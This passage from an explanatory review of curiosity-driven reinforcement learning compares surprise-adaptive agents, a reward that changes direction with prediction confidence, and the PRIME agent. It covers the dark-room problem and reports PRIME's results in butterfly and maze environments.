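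Another limitation is that one choice applies to the whole episode. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a household robot that does routine chores but may also have to put out a fire. A surprise-adaptive robot couldn't change that choice if a fire started during the episode. Hugessen and colleagues suggest future work on letting the agent adapt at any time.

### Rewards that change direction by themselves

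More recent methods build the change of direction into a single reward. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) describes agents that predict, with confidence p, whether a certain event will happen at the next step. The reward is 1 − p if the prediction is right and pⁿ if it is wrong, where n is a constant.

With n = 4 and a confidence of 0.6, the agent earns 0.40 for a correct prediction and 0.13 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.95, it earns 0.05 for a correct prediction and 0.81 for a wrong one. An uncertain agent therefore does better by finding situations it can predict, and a confident one does better by finding exceptions.

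An agent gets no reward in a dark room once it is fully confident in its predictions there. But if its predictor is always right but stays only 60% confident, the agent gets 0.40 per step. Predicting a fair coin with 50% confidence gives an average reward of 0.28, so the agent would prefer the dark room. If its confidence in the dark room then rose to 100%, it would prefer the coin, even though there is nothing to learn from it.

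Furutanpey and Dustdar separate the two kinds of surprise instead. Their 2026 agent, PRIME, aims to maximise

information gain − λ × irreducible noise

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Information gain should dominate in unfamiliar places, so the agent explores them even if they are noisy. As it learns, the gain shrinks and the penalty gives it a reason to avoid noise.

In practice, PRIME replaces information gain with a bonus for rarely tried actions. With the published settings and before scaling, the bonus is about 0.23 for an action the agent has never tried in its current situation, and 0.004 after 99 tries. The penalty for an outcome with a variance of 0.1 is up to 0.09, so the agent gains by entering a noisy place the first time but loses by returning once the place is familiar. The penalty is smaller if the noisy place leads to something new within a few steps.

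Furutanpey and Dustdar criticise agents that switch between rewards because the value of an action can change even when the world has not. This criticism is weaker than it seems, because in both MOSS and the surprise-adaptive agent the policy receives an input showing whether it is currently rewarded for increasing or reducing surprise. PRIME's reward also changes during training, but it stays fixed within windows of 1,000 steps, so the learning problem provably has a unique solution in each window.

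They are only partly right that the dark-room problem doesn't arise for PRIME. The agent has no incentive to stay in one state, as they say, but it can still stay within a set of predictable ones. In a world with several still rooms and several noisy ones, an agent that has learned everything gets about zero reward in the still rooms and negative reward in the noisy ones, so it stays among the still rooms. Unlike a SMiRL agent, it loses no reward by moving between them, but it has no reason to move either.

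In the butterfly world, PRIME caught an average of 3.47 butterflies per episode, and RND caught 3.26. In the maze, PRIME's best exit rate over 20 consecutive episodes averaged 79%, but the rate had fallen to 4% by the end of training. All the agents with intrinsic rewards declined late in training, while an agent with a task reward kept finding the exit in 14 of 15 runs. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this decline, because an agent that has learned the maze has nothing more to gain from it. They recommend saving the policy at its peak and using it as a starting point for a task.

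Neither environment tests how PRIME deals with persistent noise, because butterflies disappear when the agent catches them and the maze has no randomness. The designers also left the butterflies' positions out of the visit counts, so the agent didn't have to discover that their movements were noise. Furutanpey and Dustdar leave a test with persistent noise and a direct comparison with the switching agents to later work.
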